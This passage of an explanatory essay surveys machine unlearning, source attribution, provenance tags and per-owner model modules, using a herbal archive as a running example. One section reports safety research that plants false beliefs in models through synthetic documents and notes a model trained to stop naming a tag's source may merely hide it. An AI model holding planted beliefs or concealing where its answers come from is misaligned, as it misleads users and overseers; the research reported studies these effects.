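and that the same holds with Θ′ and Θ_R swapped. In words, whatever test someone applies to the model, the unlearned model and the retrained one must give any particular result almost equally often. For example, take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, and suppose that a test for traces of the archive gives a false alarm on 5 percent of models that never trained on it. The test can then flag at most 0.05 × 1.105 + 0.001, or about 5.6 percent, of the unlearned models. With ε and δ both zero, unlearning is exact.

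Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Unseen Threat* that slightly altered inputs can distinguish an unlearned model from a retrained one even when the difference between them is small enough to meet the guarantee. They also tested image classifiers on small photographs. For more than 7 percent of the forgotten photographs, the unlearned model recognized slightly altered versions that a retrained model tended to miss, which they call residual knowledge.

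### Retraining one shard out of twenty

Retraining from scratch without the source is exact by definition, but it takes a full training run. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the work with a method called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer has to set it up before training starts, by dividing the data into shards and training a separate model on each, with no information passing between them. All the models answer each query, and the developer combines their answers, for instance by majority vote. Each document influences only one model, so the developer has to retrain only that model if the document is withdrawn.

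With 20 shards and ten trillion tokens, each model trains on 500 billion tokens, so retraining after one withdrawal takes 5 percent of the work of a full run. The developer can save more by dividing each shard into slices. With 50 slices, for example, the developer trains in 50 steps, first on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on, and saves a copy of the weights before adding each slice. If training on one slice takes one unit of work, the whole sequence takes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 units. Removing a document in the last slice requires repeating only the last step, which takes 50 units, or 25.5 times less work. In this best case, retraining takes 20 × 25.5 = 510 times less work than full retraining. If the document is in the first slice, slicing saves nothing beyond the factor of 20. Averaged over all 50 positions, slicing saves about a third of the work of retraining a shard.

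The savings shrink as requests accumulate. If 60 people each withdraw one document and the documents lie in random shards, the expected number of untouched shards is 20 × 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.9, so the developer has to retrain about 19. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding stops helping at around three requests per shard. A single archive of 2,000 documents scattered at random would reach all 20 shards. To avoid this, the developer would have to keep each supplier's material together, ideally next to that of other suppliers who are likely to leave. In the extreme case, each source has its own module that the developer can switch off.

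Isolation also lowers accuracy, because each model learns from less data. In tests with 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues retrained 4.63 times faster after 8 requests on shopping records and 2.45 times faster after 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both tests. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, retraining after 39 requests was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the top five guesses. Starting from a model already trained on other data could reduce such losses to about 2 points, but SISA then offers no efficient way to remove anything from that earlier training.

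A language model resembles the ImageNet case more than the shopping records because it depends on broad data. Using twenty full-sized models would also take twenty times the computation for every answer. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) adds that a developer can't apply such a method to a model already trained in the ordinary way.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) describes SISA-type methods as exact only if deletion requests don't depend on what the model has produced. This directly affects suppliers' leverage, because a supplier who withdraws because the model misrepresented it breaks that condition. Drawing the shards independently of one another fixes the problem, but a document may then land in several shards or none, and the method saves less computation.

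A developer with a single model can use a simpler method related to slicing. *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers save the weights often during training. If a supplier's material later proves to be unauthorized, the developer returns to the last copy saved before that material was used and resumes training without it. If the archive's documents were all used in the final tenth of training, the developer repeats only that tenth. If they were spread throughout, as they would be after ordinary shuffling, the developer has to restart from near the beginning.

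### Running the training backwards

Most work on language models tries to avoid retraining altogether and alters the finished weights. The basic method is *gradient ascent*. It reverses the usual training step, so that the model gets worse at predicting the withdrawn text. Since this soon damages everything else, developers usually mix in ordinary training on the data that stays. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, write the combined goal, apart from a term that keeps the weights small, as making this difference as small as possible:

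(average loss on the data that stays) − (average loss on the withdrawn data)

This expression does not refer to the model that would have existed without the source. After training on both the archive and the encyclopedia, the toy model gives "pain" a probability of 71 percent, whereas training on the encyclopedia alone would give 62 percent. One ascent step on the archive's sentence, with the same step size as before, lowers the probability to 64 percent, a second to 56 and a third to 45, which is below the 50 percent the model gave before any training. Each step lowers the probability more than the last because the gradient grows as the model gets worse, and only someone who has already retrained the model without the archive would know to stop near 62 percent. The encyclopedia contains the same sentence, so the ascent also destroys what the model learned from the encyclopedia, which was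 never withdrawn.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues make both points in general form. A retrained model should perform about as well on the forgotten items as on new items of the same kind, and a good model performs rather well on those. If the forgotten set is a random sample of |F| training items, the probability that the two accuracies differ by *e* or more is at most 2 exp(−2|F|*e*²). For 2,000 items and a difference of 5 percentage points, this bound is less than one in 10,000. Making performance on the forgotten items as low as possible is therefore the wrong goal. They also proved that, for a simple classifier, the method can move the weights away from the retrained solution when the withdrawn data correlate with the remaining data, in which case it would be better to leave the model unchanged.

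Experiments compared 100 unlearned image classifiers with 100 retrained ones. Most unlearning settings either changed almost nothing or broke the model. Some settings worked on one set of data to be forgotten, but removing 0.2 percent of the data took about a quarter as much computation as full retraining.

More careful methods do better on the narrower task of preventing word-for-word recall. Scharrenberg and Sun (2025) report in *Copyright Infringement by Large Language Models in the EU* that methods aimed at particular passages sharply reduce such recall while preserving general ability. These methods offer little protection against paraphrase, and determined users can often get around them. They may be useful to a novelist whose main worry is copied chapters, but they are less useful for the willow-bark remedy, which can do harm in any wording.

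### Deleted or only suppressed

A model that no longer produces the archive's text may have lost the information or may still hold it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes most gradient-based methods as suppressing the information without removing it, and true forgetting in large language models as an open problem.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a simple test of whether unlearning removes information or only suppresses it. The researchers asked an unlearned model to name a fictitious author from a birthplace and date of birth, then asked again and supplied the opening words of the answer, up to the name. The model then gave the supposedly forgotten name for about 90 percent of the queries. Unlearning had mainly suppressed the usual way of starting the answer. Because the authors were invented, the model could hardly have learned their names from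 another source, so this is strong evidence that the information was still in the weights.

Measurements inside models are consistent with this. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's internal states on the same inputs before and after unlearning, layer by layer. The states stayed nearly the same in the first two-thirds of the layers, apart from a somewhat larger change for Chinese, and diverged sharply only near the output.

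Information that remains in a model after removal can resurface without anyone trying to recover it. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), researchers erased a concept from networks trained on logical clauses, then trained the networks further on unrelated clauses. The concept re-emerged, and the new training had moved the weights almost exactly back along the path of the erasure. If language models behave similarly, a developer could remove the herbal archive, later fine-tune the model on customer-service conversations, and unknowingly restore some of the archive.

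Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, though they didn't test an unlearning method. They trained a small model on English and French, then continued in English only. The model's internal representations of French began to fade after about a hundred steps, well after it had stopped writing French. When the researchers reintroduced French before that point, the model recovered it immediately, but afterwards it relearned much more slowly. In their experiments with an artificial grammar, the gap was several orders of magnitude. The outputs changed because training pushed them steadily in one direction, whereas the internal representations decayed as random noise accumulated. Noise builds up more slowly than a steady push, so with a step size ten times smaller, suppression takes ten times as many steps and real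 forgetting takes a hundred times as many.

Most of these tests used small models or invented facts, and better methods may close the gap. But a developer who stops once the model no longer produces the archive's text has probably stopped too early.

### A dispute about the word

Yoon and colleagues think the term "unlearning" has made such mistakes easier. Researchers now use it for lowering the probability of certain phrases, scrambling the model's internal states on a topic, overwriting a fact, training the model to decline, and filtering its outputs. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term for deleting a defined dataset, where success means that the resulting model matches one retrained without that data. They regard the rest as behavior control, which is often worthwhile but has a different goal.

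A list of 2,000 files specifies exactly what to remove, but an instruction to forget Stephen King requires someone to decide whether it covers his life, his novels, quotations from them and the films that other people made. Retraining a model can't settle that policy decision.

Tests often fail to separate the two goals. TOFU, a benchmark built on fictitious authors, compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, but Yoon and colleagues found that some later papers used it without this comparison and only counted failures to answer. A model that declines every question would then score perfectly, although a retrained model might answer many of them from other sources. Counting failures also misses what Yoon and colleagues call derived capabilities. For example, a model trained without permission on another company's worked mathematics solutions might, after "unlearning", fail to reproduce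 any of them but still be better at mathematics because of them. If a model retrained without the solutions would lack that skill, the unlearned model has to lose it too.

Yoon and colleagues accept two reasonable objections. People whose private addresses are in a dataset mainly want the model not to reveal them, and may not care what remains in the weights. Retraining a frontier model just to provide a comparison is also out of reach for most researchers. Yoon and colleagues would accept a smaller retraining study or another stated substitute as the reference. They would even accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if researchers added qualifiers and tied each one to a guarantee. The difference between removing a source and suppressing answers still has practical consequences for a supplier. If the archive asks the developer to remove its documents and the developer instead trains the model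 to decline questions about willow bark, the model may still use the archive's material in other answers, and it will no longer give the encyclopedia's good account of willow bark.

Bogen and colleagues had earlier made a similar distinction between removing data and suppressing outputs, and they were doubtful about both. Suppression leaves the data's influence in the weights. Removal doesn't stop the model from producing something similar, and someone must decide what belongs to the source. If a person asks a developer to delete photographs of her, it may be unclear whether the request covers family photographs or pictures in which she walks past in the background. The archive would face the same question about a student's thesis that quotes twelve of its interviews. Either kind of unlearning can also change the model's answers on seemingly unrelated subjects.

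### Harm to the data that stay

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, February 2026) showed that when one supplier withdraws its data, even perfect retraining can expose the data of suppliers who stay.

The simplest example from Cohen and colleagues uses a median. Five people contribute the numbers 3, 7, 12, 20 and 31, and the operator publishes the median, 12. The person who contributed 20 then withdraws. If the operator reports the lower of the two middle numbers that remain, the new median is 7, which reveals the number of someone who did nothing. Publishing a median already reveals one person's exact number, so Cohen and colleagues also constructed a task that an operator can perform once while revealing almost nothing about anyone. The operator answers a block of numerical questions about the dataset, with some noise added, and the number of dummy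 entries in the dataset determines which block. An attacker contributes the dummies and withdraws them one at a time. After each withdrawal, a perfectly retrained system must answer the block for the new number of dummies. By combining the answers, the attacker can reconstruct almost the entire dataset. The number of dummies needed can grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the dataset.

Under a different proposed standard, an observer who sees the updates after each withdrawal must learn nothing about the remaining data beyond what the first published result and the withdrawn items already reveal. A published sum meets this standard. If five numbers add up to 73 and 20 is withdrawn, the operator publishes 53, which anyone who knew the original sum and the withdrawn number could have worked out.

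The task is artificial, and the theorem shows what perfect retraining permits, which may be far from what happens in a language model trained on trillions of tokens. I am more concerned about a simpler attack that Cohen and colleagues describe as well known, in which someone compares a model's outputs before and after a withdrawal to learn about the withdrawn item. A community that withdraws a ceremonial song may give strangers a way to look for it, especially if the developer released the older model's weights for download, because the developer can't recall those copies.

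### What withdrawal leaves unsettled

Removal, if it works, meets the condition of withdrawal on notice. It can't meet the condition of faithful representation, because the model would no longer have the archive's material to represent, and it can't ensure that a person checks answers about doses before users see them. Users will still ask about herbal remedies, and the model may still answer from travel blogs, health sites and the student's thesis. If those second-hand accounts leave out the warning about children, the answers could be worse than before. The archive's conditions also wouldn't cover these answers, since the developer would no longer be using its documents.

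Bogen and colleagues give a real example of second-hand learning. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse but included people's own photographs, some of them from Disney theme parks. The model draws a recognizable Mickey Mouse when asked. It is in effect a model retrained without Disney's pictures, and it still learned the character from other sources.

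Defenders of unlearning can reply that this criticism mistakes the purpose of removal, which they see as a sanction. A landlord's right to end a lease gives the tenant a reason to be careful, even though ending the lease doesn't repair damage already done. On this view, removal works best when the threat of it deters violations and nobody has to use it.

Removal is a weak sanction in one respect, because the developer keeps what it gained in the meantime. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that a company that trained on unauthorized data saved the cost of a licence and reached the market sooner, and that later deletion takes back neither advantage. They argue that even perfect unlearning can't undo the original violation, and that remedies may have to extend to the profits and sometimes to the model itself. Their argument concerns unlawful training, but the herbal archive gave permission and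 later withdrew it, so the developer may have done nothing wrong before the notice arrived. Its obligations after that depend mostly on the two parties' written agreement.

This leaves room for approximate removal. Bogen and colleagues expect courts and regulators to ask for reasonable efforts, and cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain search results in EU countries without necessarily deleting the underlying data. Scharrenberg and Sun want the law to accept certified unlearning bounds and records of resistance to attack as evidence of compliance. They concede that most certified methods assume a simpler loss function than a language model's, so for now a developer could offer test results but rarely a proof.

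A contract can partly address these problems by setting two deadlines. The developer would first suppress the archive's material within days, test the suppression by paraphrasing questions and supplying the opening words of answers, and repeat the tests after every later round of fine-tuning. It would then leave the documents out of the next model it trains from scratch, which costs almost nothing extra because that training run will happen anyway. The contract would also need to bar the developer from training the new model on text the old one wrote, since that could bring back some of the archive's material.

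## Labelling each source during training

Tracing and removal are both attempts to recover which document the model learned something from, information that ordinary training discards. A developer could keep that information by attaching it to the text before training starts. A *provenance tag* is a marker in or beside a training document that gives its origin or conditions. Each of the herbal archive's 2,000 documents might open with the archive's name, a request for credit, and a notice that a named person must approve any answer about doses.

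Tags might work because language models are already good at learning associations. If the archive's name appears beside every passage about its willow-bark tea, the model may learn to recall the name with the remedy, and perhaps the archive's conditions too. A tag of 20 tokens on each document would add only 40,000 tokens to a training run of trillions, and nobody would have to search the training data again for each answer. Unlike an influence score, tags would also let the archive check the result from outside, by asking questions that only its documents answer and counting how often the model credits it.

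A lot depends on where the tag goes and whether the training program counts the loss on it. With the tag in front of the document and no loss on the tag itself, the program minimizes

−log P(document | tag)

The model learns to use the tag as a clue to the text that follows, but never practises writing the tag. With the tag at the end and the loss counted throughout, the program minimizes

−log P(document) − log P(tag | document)

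The last term rewards the model for naming the source of what it has just read, which is much closer to giving credit.

### Tags in front of the text

Developers who put tags in front of documents have mostly wanted to train on less text. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called MeCo in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put the website's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90 percent of training and left it out for the last 10 percent. A model with 1.6 billion weights, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

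Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, reported a larger saving. Their 1.5-billion-weight model, trained with full web addresses as tags, needed 60 billion tokens to match an untagged model trained on 100 billion. But this gain appeared only when five worked examples preceded each test question; without them, the two models scored about the same. The researchers also failed to reproduce MeCo's gain, possibly because they used different data and tests.

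The tags seem to help mainly by grouping documents that belong together, rather than by teaching the model which sites to trust. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, like "7dsjuj3a-olp0", the average score stayed at 56.7, against 55.7 for ordinary training. Topic labels of two or three words, written by another model, gave 56.6. A random string contains no name to credit and no condition to follow, so a saving in training text is not evidence that the model has learned to credit sources or follow their conditions.

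Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi sorted documents into 576 fixed categories and found no benefit from these topic labels. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* by Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), helps explain the conflict. When a language model wrote an open-ended label for each document, much as in MeCo, training needed about 20 percent less text to match the untagged model. The coarse categories still gave no speed-up. A supplier's name is about as specific as a web domain, so it would probably make a useful tag in the limited sense of speeding up training.

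Tags can also change what a model writes if the operator adds one to the question. Gao and colleagues' model got 60.9 percent of commonsense questions right when the address of a trivia site came before them, and 53.6 percent with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, also improved its answers even though nobody had written any documents for it, so a tag's effect need not come from the source it names.

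A stricter test is whether a tag can bring out one source's answer when sources disagree. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles with and without tags giving each article's web address, country and continent. They asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and scored whether the model shifted toward the right answer when the country changed. They told every model the country at question time, so the only difference was whether it had trained with tags. Models with 3 billion weights shifted correctly on 24.1 percent of 1,700 question pairs with tagged training and 21.4 percent without it. For models with 1 billion weights, the figures were 7.8 and 6.0 percent.

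For the archive, the equivalent would be a model that gives the willow-bark remedy with its warning about children when the archive's tag is present, and the bloggers' version otherwise. Tagged training produced only a small gain in MAPLE, and the operator has to know that a question concerns the archive before supplying the tag, which was also the difficulty with the trigger. Ordinary users don't type provenance tags, so a supplier's conditions have to hold without them. Gao and colleagues end their training with untagged text because a model trained only on tagged text averaged 50.3 without a tag, worse than the ordinary model.

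### Teaching a model to name its sources

If users don't supply the tag, the model has to produce it. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage method for training a model to do this. First, the developer gives each document an identifier and continues training an existing model on the labelled text. Then the developer trains it on sample questions, each with an answer and the identifier of the document that supports it. The second stage covers only some of the documents, and the developer tests whether the model can cite the others.

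Khalifa and colleagues tried this on a model with 1.1 billion weights and 100,000 artificial documents of facts about fictitious people. A document might mention where one person studied and where another works. Its identifier joined the first three letters of each person's surname, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". When the model correctly answered a question about a document that the sample questions had not covered, its first choice of identifier was correct 47.3 percent of the time, compared with 39.8 percent when the identifiers were random eight-digit numbers.

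Those results required placing the identifier after every sentence, which lengthened the training text by about 80 percent and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. An identifier placed once per document worked poorly. The researchers suspect that the model then ties it to the document as a whole and can't recall it from a single fact. A single identifier worked reasonably well if the model answered, then recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier, but reciting takes extra computation, and a publisher might not welcome it. The model also needed to see each document several times, with the sentences in a different order each time.

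These conditions were favorable because each fact had only one possible source and the software allowed the model to produce only identifiers that existed. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used real text from Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers, plus invented documents that the model could not have seen before. It used titles as identifiers and again allowed only titles that existed. Adding the title at the end of each document, which the paper calls passive indexing, helped little. In the paper's alternative, active indexing, a language model writes extra training material to teach the link from title to contents and from contents to title. Some questions are about the contents of a named document, and others require an answer that combines several documents and cites each one.

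The table gives the percentage of citations that were correct for the larger of their two main models, which has 7 billion weights.

| Test material | Title at the end | With practice in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| Web pages | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| Scientific papers | 2.4 | 32.6 |
| Invented documents | 2.4 | 24.4 |

Scores on Wikipedia start high because its article titles are easy to guess. An answer about Bill Gates probably belongs to the article "Bill Gates", and even a model that was not trained on the labelled documents scored 20 percent. On scientific papers, the practice material improved scores substantially, but two out of three citations were still wrong. The practice material was about seven times as long as the original documents.

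In a further experiment on the invented documents alone, Huang and colleagues measured memorizing a title separately from using it. Plain repetition raised the share of documents the model could name from their full text from 27.0 to 74.6 percent, but its accuracy when citing sources for its own answers fell from 7.8 to 6.0 percent. Active indexing raised these figures to 95.2 and 54.2 percent. In a separate test on the same documents, citation accuracy was still rising when the practice material reached 16 times their length. Larger models also did better in the main tests, so current frontier models might do much better than these if their developers trained them this way. The archive could reasonably ask developers to do so, and Khalifa and colleagues point out that a developer could label only the sources that need citing rather than the whole web.

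On the Wikipedia and web questions, Huang and colleagues counted a citation as correct if the cited document supports the claim, whether or not the model learned the claim there. A model might learn the willow-bark remedy mostly from an encyclopedia and credit the archive, or the other way round, and still be marked correct. This standard is often good enough for readers, who want a document they can check, but it is a weak basis for dividing money among sources according to their influence on the model.

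### Notices about how to take a text

The tags described so far only name a source. A condition is also meant to change what the model does with the text. The closest experiments come from research on planting false beliefs in models, which safety researchers do to study how models behave in situations the researchers cannot stage.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, wrote tens of thousands of documents that treat a false claim as true, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. After training on them, a 70-billion-weight model used the claim in recipes and oven software, and defended it in arguments. The researchers then repeated the training with a disclaimer at the top of every document. In one version, they warned that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In a longer version, they also pointed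 out which parts were false.

The disclaimers weakened models' belief only in the most absurd claims, such as a new law of gravity, and made little or no difference for more plausible ones. A more conspicuous warning that the document was a fake from "Makebelievistan" worked no better. Yet when asked whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified the disclaimer and classified the text as false. Either they didn't use this ability during training, or they used it and absorbed the claims anyway. Replacing well-known institutions with invented ones as the supposed source, or removing all names, also had no strong effect.

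One kind of notice did work: an instruction to pretend the false facts were true. The researchers trained the model on conversations that opened with this instruction, and the model no longer held the false beliefs when they tested it without the instruction. When they repeated the experiment with documents, the instruction weakened the beliefs but didn't fully prevent them. Slocum and colleagues think the instruction directs the changes from training into the part of the model that plays roles and away from the part that answers sincerely. On this account, a notice works when it changes what the model is doing as it produces the text, which a warning label doesn't do.

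An archive's notice about doses might have a different effect, because these notices concerned truth rather than permission and the researchers trained on huge numbers of documents that all supported one claim. Still, a notice that the text is false is less subtle than a request to consult a named person before repeating a dose. It is about as strong a reason as a document can contain for treating its contents with care, and it had almost no effect when the claims were plausible.

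A tag might at least confine what the model learns, so that the model uses it only when the tag is present. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tested something close to this in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* They trained an 8-billion-weight model on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact placed before it in a special tag, and then put new false facts in the tag. The trained model answered 86 percent of simple questions as if the new fact were true and without mentioning the tag, up from 9 percent before training.

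Limiting those beliefs to tagged prompts took extra work. When the researchers trained on the tagged documents alone, the false beliefs also appeared without the tag, at a rate of 56 percent with the smallest step size and 77 percent with the largest. They therefore added ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant one, and trained the model to answer them as it had before. With the step size they chose, belief without the tag stayed at the untrained model's level, but doubling the step size made the false beliefs appear without the tag too.

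The toy model reproduces the leak if we add a second weight, *v*, that counts only when the archive's tag is present. The probability of "pain" is then 1/(1 + e^(−(w + v))) with the tag and 1/(1 + e^(−w)) without it, and both weights start at 0. One training step on the tagged document raises both weights by 0.50, since both contributed to the prediction. The probability rises to 73 percent with the tag and 62 percent without it. The second figure is the same as if the document had been untagged during training.

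If the model then trains on one untagged document in which a different word follows, *w* falls by 0.62 and *v* doesn't change, so the probability drops to 47 percent without the tag but only to 59 percent with it. The contrast between tagged and untagged examples is what confines the learned prediction to tagged text. With enough such contrast, a tag could serve as a credential that gives approved users access to a source's material, though the material would still be stored in shared weights.

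### Labels lost on the way

All of these experiments began with intact tags. But Fan and colleagues note in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that developers routinely discard a document's address, author and date while preparing the text. A website's machine-readable signals about AI use can disappear in the same way, because they are attached to the site and not to its text.

Nobody seems to count how many conditions are lost at that stage, but there are good figures for a neighboring one. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026) traces licence labels from datasets to the models trained on them, and then to the applications that use those models. It covers 232,270 such chains, with 3,120 datasets and 5,556 models from the sharing site Hugging Face and 24,076 applications from the code site GitHub. It uses the term *licence laundering* for cases where a definite licence appears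 downstream of material that had none, or where one type of licence replaces another.

In 62.3 percent of the chains, at least one link had no declared licence. When the dataset had no declared licence, the model trained on it still had a definite one 88.8 percent of the time. Among the 87,639 chains with a licence at every link, permissive licences, which impose few conditions, persisted from dataset to application in 95.1 percent of cases. Every type of licence with more demanding obligations persisted in fewer than 7 percent of cases. Share-alike licences, which require anyone who adapts the material to pass on the same terms, persisted in 739 of 15,678 chains, or 4.7 percent.

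Most of the loss of licence terms happened between dataset and model. One image dataset, wukong100m, forbids commercial use and adaptations, and none of the 89 models trained on it carried those terms. Jewitt and colleagues suspect that developers who can't satisfy a condition choose a permissive label or drop the label. If so, the 95.1 percent reflects habit more than care, because a developer who labels everything permissive will preserve every permissive licence without reading any of them.

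The study has limits. Only 7.1 percent of the models on Hugging Face declare their training data, and the sample favors popular models. The researchers compared labels, not full legal texts, and a changed label isn't always a breach, since whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it is disputed. But the labels in this study were easy to read and sat in a field made for them, so a condition in the catalogue record beside a transcript is less likely to be honored. Jewitt and colleagues advise rights holders to back their labels with contracts or restricted access.

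### Rules taught by example

Even if every document enters training with its conditions attached, the model processes those conditions as more text. If the training program computes no loss on a condition, the condition serves only as context for predicting the words that follow. If the program does compute that loss, the model learns which words such notices usually contain and might become very good at writing them. The loss doesn't increase in either case when the model breaks the condition. A model could predict the archive's notice about doses perfectly and still give a patient a dose without approval, and this training would not penalize it.

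A written condition may still have an effect. The instruction to pretend made a large difference, and a model that has learned a notice might repeat it when a user asks about the archive. But any such effect is a by-product, and the developer would have to measure it before promising it to a supplier.

Supporters of tags can reasonably reply that developers never relied on documents alone to teach models how to behave. They also train models on sample conversations and graded tasks. A tag could identify the source, and these separate examples could teach the model the duties attached to it. For the archive, the developer might write a few thousand conversations in which the model credits the archive correctly, keeps the warning about children, and holds back a dose until someone approves it.

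The citation experiments support this for obligations to give credit. Khalifa and colleagues' model learned to cite from examples about half the documents and could then cite many of the rest, so it hadn't just memorized answers. Huang and colleagues found that paraphrases of the same facts were less effective than their practice material, which suggests that practice in using the titles helps more than exposure alone. Sutradhar and Roger used rewards to train a model to stop naming a tag as the source of a fact, and it named the tag less often, even on kinds of question outside that training. A supplier would want the model rewarded for naming the tag. The researchers warn, though, that the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the tag, with no change in what it believes. A developer who rewarded visible compliance with a condition would have a similar doubt about whether the model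 had changed more than its visible behavior.

None of these experiments tested whether a model can learn to represent a tagged source faithfully, or to withhold an answer because of where the information came from. Withholding an answer looks harder than giving credit. A rule covering every herbal dose question would need no tags but would overwhelm the archive's reviewer. A narrower rule would require the model to recognize that it is drawing on the archive before it shows the user a dose. In Huang and colleagues' most favorable test, the model named the right document for its own answers 54 percent of the time. At that rate, nearly half of the archive's doses would reach patients without review.

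## Giving each source its own part of the model

A tagged document still updates the same weights as every other document, so what the model learns from the others can weaken the tag's effect. OpenMined, a nonprofit that promotes ways of using private data without handing it over, thinks the sources shouldn't be blended at all. In *AI’s data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, it attributes data suppliers' loss of control to two ordinary operations, addition and copying.

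Training adds every source's contribution to shared weights. Nobody can tell from the weights alone what each source contributed, just as nobody can tell whether a sum of 7 came from 1 + 6 or 2 + 5. OpenMined therefore doubts that influence functions or unlearning can recover each source's contribution. A supplier who hands over a copy of a file also loses control of its use, and whoever holds the finished model decides which questions it answers.

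OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* proposes ABC as a remedy. Under ABC, suppliers decide how much to contribute to each answer, and users decide which suppliers to rely on. The herbal archive could then help answer questions about where willow grows and decline questions about doses, without withdrawing altogether.

Some blending would remain. Grammar and arithmetic appear in nearly every source and nobody needs credit for them, so a model can learn them in shared weights. Facts that few sources contain would go into separate sections. OpenMined lists three hypotheses that this plan depends on and says that they still need testing:

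- A network can separate common knowledge from source-specific knowledge by means of privacy filters.
- The source-specific part can be divided further by source, so that each supplier controls its own section.
- The sections from different sources can be combined efficiently.

Of the three hypotheses, the one about the privacy filter has the least support. Differential privacy lets through mainly patterns that many contributors share. OpenMined wants to use it to sort what a model learns, putting whatever the filter holds back into the supplier's own section. Its figures come from recognizing handwritten digits, where differential privacy lowered accuracy from 98.3 to 90 percent in one experiment and from 99.2 to 98.5 percent in another. Recognizing ten digits involves few rare facts, so these results are weak evidence for how the filter would affect a model that has to store millions of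 them. Researchers have tested the other two hypotheses more directly, by building a language model out of separately trained parts.

### One module per owner

In *FLEXOLMO*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) describe a model of this kind from the Allen Institute for AI. A language model is a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention part passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Developers normally train all of these together to save computation. FlexOlmo instead keeps what it learns from each owner's data in a separate *expert module*, a set of feed-forward networks for all the layers.

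The developer first trains a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of public web text and gives every owner a copy. Each owner then sets up a model on its own computers with two modules, the public one and a duplicate of it. The owner freezes everything except the duplicate and trains that on its own data, using 50 billion tokens in the experiments. The owners never exchange data, but their modules stay compatible because each was trained alongside the same frozen public module.

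The owner also prepares a router vector, a list of numbers that determines when the router picks its module. It runs sample documents through an embedder, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its content, and takes the average. It then adjusts this vector while training the module. Finally, the developer collects all the modules and vectors and joins them into one model without further training. At each layer, the router multiplies the token's internal state *x* by every router vector *r* to get a score. The layer's output is a weighted sum of what the best-scoring modules M produce:

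output = Σ softmax(rᵢ · x) Mᵢ(x)

Softmax turns scores into shares that add up to 100 percent. For example, two modules with scores of 2 and 1 would get shares of 73 and 27 percent. The full FlexOlmo model has eight modules and uses four for each token. The developer removes an owner's data by deleting that owner's module and router vector.

The toy model shows why this should work. Suppose the encyclopedia is public and the developer trains the shared weight *w* on it, reaching 0.50. The developer then freezes *w* and trains a separate weight, *a*, on the archive, with the probability of "pain" now equal to 1/(1 + e^(−(w + a))). The archive's training step raises *a* by 0.38, so the total is 0.88, the same as in ordinary training. Deleting *a* leaves exactly the model that would have existed without the archive, with a weight of 0.50, so the developer doesn't need a log or an estimate of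 the archive's influence.

### The price of keeping sources apart

FlexOlmo averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks with public text and seven other collections, including news, Reddit posts and academic papers. The public model averaged 42.4. The gain was largest where the model had learned least from the public text. The mathematics score rose from 8.2 to 48.5, while the score on nine sets of general multiple-choice questions rose only from 68.7 to 70.8.

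FlexOlmo's advantage over the public model is unsurprising, since it trains on much more data. In a smaller test with four collections, Shi and colleagues also trained an ordinary mixture-of-experts model on all the data together. It scored 51.5, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, and the public model scored 36.9, so FlexOlmo kept about three-quarters of the benefit of the extra data. The largest loss was in coding, where FlexOlmo scored 17.3 and the ordinary model scored 27.0. The ordinary model used about twice as much computation as FlexOlmo. When the researchers limited it to the same amount, which halved its training data, it scored only 46.3. A developer might well accept FlexOlmo's loss in performance if it gave access to data that owners would otherwise refuse to share.

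These results support the hypotheses about dividing knowledge by source and recombining it, at least for eight large collections. They don't test the privacy filter, because the developer treats public text as common and everything else as owned.

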